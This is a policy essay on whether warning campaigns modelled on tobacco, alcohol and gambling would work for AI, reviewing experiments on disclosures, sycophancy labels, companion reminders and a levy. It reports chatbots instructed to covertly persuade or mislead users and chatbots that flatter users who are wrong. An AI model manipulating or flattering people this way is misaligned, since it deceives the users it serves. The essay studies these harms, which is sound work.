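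Pooled across both experiments, the warning reduced the shift by about two points on a 100-point scale, a smaller effect than "half" suggests. People also answered straight after the conversation, and some who had read that a chatbot might manipulate them may not have wanted to admit that it had. One experiment asked people to choose which of two charities would receive a donation. That choice is less likely to reflect such reluctance, but it was only one of the five questions in the measure.

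Participants in both experiments received only one warning, just before or during the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect to weaken as people get used to such disclosures. They add that a disclosure of purpose is only as reliable as what the company or campaign behind the chatbot reports, so they recommend making it binding and open to audit. If the company writes the disclosure and nobody checks it, it has the same weakness as the voluntary alcohol messages.

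### Warnings about flattery

Warnings seem to help less when the chatbot agrees with the user. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In their experiment, 2,610 people described a real personal conflict to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. They saw either no message above the chat or a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might also agree with users who were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

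The plain AI banner made no detectable difference. The two stronger banners reduced people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But they did not significantly reduce people's certainty that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without changing its influence, and may offer "a false sense of protection".

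The experiment can't rule out a useful effect on people's sense of being right, though any effect is likely to be small. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which allow comparison between different scales. The significant reductions in trust and perceived objectivity were between 0.11 and 0.18, and the reductions in how far people felt they were in the right were not much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.09. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the intervals for the 0.08 and 0.09 results extend to 0.19 and 0.20.

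Warnings roughly halved the influence of chatbots that argued against people's views but had much less effect on a chatbot that took their side. One explanation is that people already want to resist a chatbot that disagrees with them and only need a reason, while someone who enjoys being told they are right has little wish to resist. If so, most harms from companion chatbots will be hard to prevent with warnings, for the same reason that warnings do little for a gambler who wants to keep playing.

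### Reminders that a companion is not human

New York and California require companion chatbots to regularly remind some users that they are not talking to a person. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion article in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticise such rules. They argue that people attached to chatbots already know they aren't talking to a person, that many confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding strengthens the attachment.

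They also argue that reminders could do harm. A lonely person who hears again that their only source of comfort is not human may feel lonelier. They fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the chatbot, and they cite the last message of a young person who had expressed such a wish. One message can't show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts, and the article reports no experiment on reminders. But the risk is serious enough to test before more legislatures copy these laws, and the authors suggest studying both when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them.

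The nearest experiment gives the reminders some support. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), university students exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The researchers had collected the partner's answers in advance from either a person or a language model. Students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter replies, but they still grew closer to it.

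This was a first meeting between strangers, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot interrupts a companionship that has lasted several months. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

California also requires chatbots to remind children to take breaks. Research on social media warnings suggests that other messages would be more persuasive. Stanford (2026) describes a study, led by Anna Grummon, in which teenagers and young adults rated 15 possible warnings. Warnings about harm to mental health in general, or about depression and anxiety, resonated most. According to HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens young adults*, participants expected every health warning except one about addiction to work better than a suggestion to take a break from the screen. These are ratings,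 so they are more useful for choosing between draft warnings than for predicting what teenagers would do.

### Messages about severe risks

Studies of messages about catastrophe measure concern, because there is no personal behaviour to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

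People who choose to attend such an event are unlike the general public, and there was no comparison group. Some may also have given the answer they thought was expected. The difference between newcomers and experts is more interesting, and it fits another study. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who were given articles on AI safety to read showed only a slight rise in concern, too weak to establish an effect.

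A public campaign about AI would mostly reach people who know little about the subject, so it could probably raise concern. That doesn't mean it should, because these people are easily persuaded of mistaken views as well as correct ones.

### Whom people believe

Surveys don't agree on which messengers people trust most about AI risk, partly because researchers ask about different kinds of trust. Someone may trust a chatbot to give correct answers, a company to behave responsibly, or a government to regulate AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating these as interchangeable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in companies, trust in government and trust in the technology were distinct. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing AI down, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were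 more likely to support regulation.

Scientists may not be a neutral alternative to industry as a source of warnings about AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes earlier research in which people who trusted scientists and technology companies to develop AI responsibly were also more favourable to its development. Many AI scientists work for these companies, so people who know this may not see a scientist's warning as independent.

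These correlations don't show whether the same warning would work better from a scientist than from a company. An inexpensive experiment could settle that by showing people identical warnings attributed to one or the other. The alcohol and gambling experiments suggest that the messenger matters less than the content, and most people who saw the court-ordered signs about smoking trusted them even though cigarette makers had paid for them. An AI company's warning might be credible for the same reason, since it too appears to go against the company's interest.

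### Where AI differs from cigarettes, alcohol and gambling

Smokers can avoid most of the harm of smoking by quitting, and much of the evidence on warnings is about whether they help people quit. Users can avoid some harms from AI in a similar way, by checking answers, ignoring flattery or no longer confiding in a chatbot. But people can't protect themselves from losing a job to AI, or from a catastrophe it causes, by not using it. For harms like these, a warning can only work by building political support for regulation.

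Second-hand smoke is a better comparison for catastrophic AI risk than lung cancer in smokers, because it harms people who did not choose it. California's campaign covered second-hand smoke while local governments there were passing smoke-free laws, but nobody has separated the campaign's effect on those laws from other influences. The evidence that warnings lead to laws is therefore weaker than the evidence that they help individuals quit, and a campaign on catastrophic risk would have to rely on the weaker evidence.

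The evidence of harm is also less settled for some AI risks than for smoking. It is easy to show that chatbots give wrong answers, and there is experimental evidence that they can be sycophantic, but predictions of catastrophe rest on arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

AI facts also go out of date quickly. The American alcohol label has kept the same words since 1989, and they are still true. A notice giving a chatbot's error rate could be wrong within months because the model has improved or people have begun using it for harder tasks. The experiments age too. Kleinert's team used answers from an early Google chatbot, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that their results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. People's responses to warnings probably change more slowly than the models do.

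Finally, public alarm may not hurt AI companies as it hurt cigarette makers. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and cigarette makers never volunteered anything like it.

The executives may have been candid. Many of them had worried about these risks before their companies were worth much, independent scientists signed the same statement, and it gave critics and regulators a quotation to use against the companies. Alternatively, the warning may have been good advertising, because saying a product could end civilisation suggests it is powerful enough to be worth buying and investing in. Talk of distant catastrophe can also draw attention away from present harms, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

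Both can be true of the same person, and motives are hard to establish without internal documents like those from the tobacco cases. It is more useful to ask what a company gives up by issuing a warning. It gives up very little by making a statement about AI in general. It gives up more by publishing how often its own chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or by supporting a rule that would delay its next model, so these actions are better evidence of candour.

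### The findings one by one

| Finding from tobacco, alcohol and gambling | Does it hold for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans that ask for responsible use do little | Likely to hold | A notice to check important information had no measurable effect on medical students |
| Specific facts work better than slogans | Only if the fact is new to users and they can act on it | Disclosing a chatbot's aim halved its influence, but disclosing that it was AI did nothing |
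| Outside control produces better warnings | Only if the outside body can get the companies' data | Companies know the most about how their models fail |
| Counter-marketing reduces use | Unsupported | It worked, if it did, by making abstinence attractive to teenagers |
| A compulsory levy raises more money, more reliably, than donations | Likely to hold | This depends on the law, and little on the product |
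| Companies delay or weaken warnings through lobbying and lawsuits | Likely to hold | A trade association has already sued over social media labels in four states |

The condition on specific facts explains several results. The house-edge label gave gamblers information many had misunderstood, and the intent disclosure revealed something a chatbot had been instructed to hide. Smokers, however, already know that smoking causes cancer, and chatbot users already know that they are talking to a machine. Campaign designers should find out what people don't know before choosing a message. For AI, they would have to ask repeatedly because what people don't know will keep changing.

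Experiments that compared industry messages about alcohol and gambling with independent ones found little difference between them. The stronger argument for independent control is that companies leave out harms, such as addiction in "Think. Don't Smoke" or breast cancer on websites funded by the alcohol industry. AI companies can also leave out warnings. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports a study of how models from OpenAI, Google and others responded to health questions and medical images. In 2025, only 1% of outputs included a warning that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance. Such warnings may have become less necessary as the models improved, but the companies decided this without having to justify it.

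An outside body could write a better warning only if it knew what to warn about. The dangers of tobacco became public through epidemiology that anyone with access to medical records could do. The best evidence on how chatbots fail is in AI companies' conversation logs and internal tests. An independently funded foundation without access to these would have to rely on published research, which often covers models the companies have since replaced.

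Counter-marketing has the least evidence for carrying over to AI. The "truth" campaign offered teenagers a rebellious identity, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent for a tool that many people need at work. In the closest AI evidence, people who saw the chatbot's hidden instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties (by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale). Exposing a company's conduct might therefore build support for regulation, but this evidence doesn't show that it would reduce harm.

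A levy on AI would probably raise money reliably, as the British gambling levy did in its first year. The gambling levy shrinks if prevention works, but this might be less of a problem for an AI levy because AI companies could make their products safer without losing revenue. However, a levy on revenue gives the body that receives it a reason to want the industry to grow.

Delay would do more damage with AI than with tobacco. The corrective statements on cigarettes were still accurate after an eleven-year dispute. That is nearly three times as long as ChatGPT has existed, and a warning that names an AI model or capability would be out of date long before such a dispute ended. Legislators therefore have a reason to set the duty to warn and the subject of the warning in law, and to let an agency update the facts.

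### What a 1% levy could pay for

Suppose that AI companies earn a combined $50 billion a year from American customers. This is a round figure for illustration. A levy of 1%, close to what British online gambling companies pay, would raise $500 million. If 30% went to prevention, as in Britain, the communication budget could be at most

$50 billion × 0.01 × 0.30 = $150 million a year

Each additional $10 billion in revenue would add $30 million. The budget for communication alone would be lower, because prevention also covers work such as training and support services.

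The $150 million is half of what cigarette makers owed the American Legacy Foundation for public education in each of its best-funded years, and the audience would be much larger. The foundation had about $12 a year for each of the roughly 24 million Americans aged 12 to 17, while the AI campaign would have 56 cents for each of about 270 million adults. If it also concentrated on 12- to 17-year-olds, it would have about $6 each, before allowing for 25 years of inflation. A campaign that tried to tell everyone about everything would be spread too thinly to be noticed, so it would make sense to choose one audience and one or two facts.

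One good candidate for a warning is that a chatbot may have instructions to persuade, since this warning has the best experimental results. Advertisements would do less than a notice at the start of a conversation, because people would see them days or weeks earlier and might forget them. If the campaign made 1 adult in 100 noticeably harder to mislead, it would help 2.7 million people at about $56 each, which might be worthwhile if it prevented even a small share of costly scams. If it helped only 1 in 1,000, the cost would be about $560 each, which would be hard to defend.

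Researchers could not tell these outcomes apart by asking people whether they remembered the campaign. A better plan would be to run the campaign in a randomly chosen half of the country's 210 television markets for the first year and in the rest a year later. Researchers would then invite a random sample from each half to talk to a chatbot instructed to mislead them, as Orchinik and Rand did, and compare how far people's views moved. They would tell participants the truth afterwards. Online advertisements cross the borders between markets, so they would need separate handling, but researchers could randomise them by person or by postcode.

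The sample would have to be large. Suppose the main outcome is the share of people who check an important answer elsewhere, and that share is 20% without the campaign. Researchers would need about 25,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. At $20 per interval interview, that comes to about $1 million, less than 1% of the budget. In practice they would need more people, because people in the same market tend to resemble one another. This would be a much stronger test than the experiment with "truth" advertising, which had only seven communities.

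AI companies could supply even better evidence, such as how often users open the sources a chatbot cites. A law imposing a levy could require companies to share this data in a form that protects privacy. It could also require the evaluators to publish their plans in advance and their results whatever they find.

### The case against such campaigns

The strongest reason for caution is that a campaign can take the place of regulation. The Portman Group's use of "Drink Free Days" in Scotland is one example, and Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels on flattering chatbots would reassure legislators without protecting users. They would prefer companies to change how the models behave. Three members of their team work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, though the recommendation does not obviously suit their employers. If a company issues a warning about a fault it could fix, millions of users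 each have to notice the fault every time.

California's experience suggests that this can be avoided, since its campaign ran alongside a tax and smoking bans. The risk seems greatest when companies offer a campaign in return for avoiding a rule, as tobacco companies did with their youth programmes. A levy that comes with regulation gives them less to bargain with. A campaign without regulation would do almost nothing about dangers that users cannot avoid.

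Campaigns can also spread contested claims. An official advertisement that put the risk of catastrophe at some percentage would lend the state's authority to one side of an expert dispute, and the Harvard survey suggests that it would most affect the people least able to judge the number. Keeping to documented failures would avoid this but leave out the harms that some experts consider most important. A campaign could instead explain that experts disagree and why, which would be accurate but unlikely to change many minds.

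Even an accurate warning can make people too suspicious. Bo and colleagues tried two other ways of making users more careful: highlighting the words the model was unsure of and leaving out its final answer. On the logic questions, both methods made people better at rejecting bad advice, but people also tended to follow good advice less often. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar problem for governments that want to use chatbots to inform the public. If an honest statement of purpose halves the effect of a chatbot that argues for a bad policy, it may also halve the effect of one that argues for vaccination.

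People may also tire of warnings. A user of a companion chatbot in California could already see several notices in one evening, and a national campaign would add to them. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, which would keep it rare enough that users still pay attention. But usually only the company can tell when errors are that likely, so such a rule would need an auditor to check that the warnings appeared when they should.
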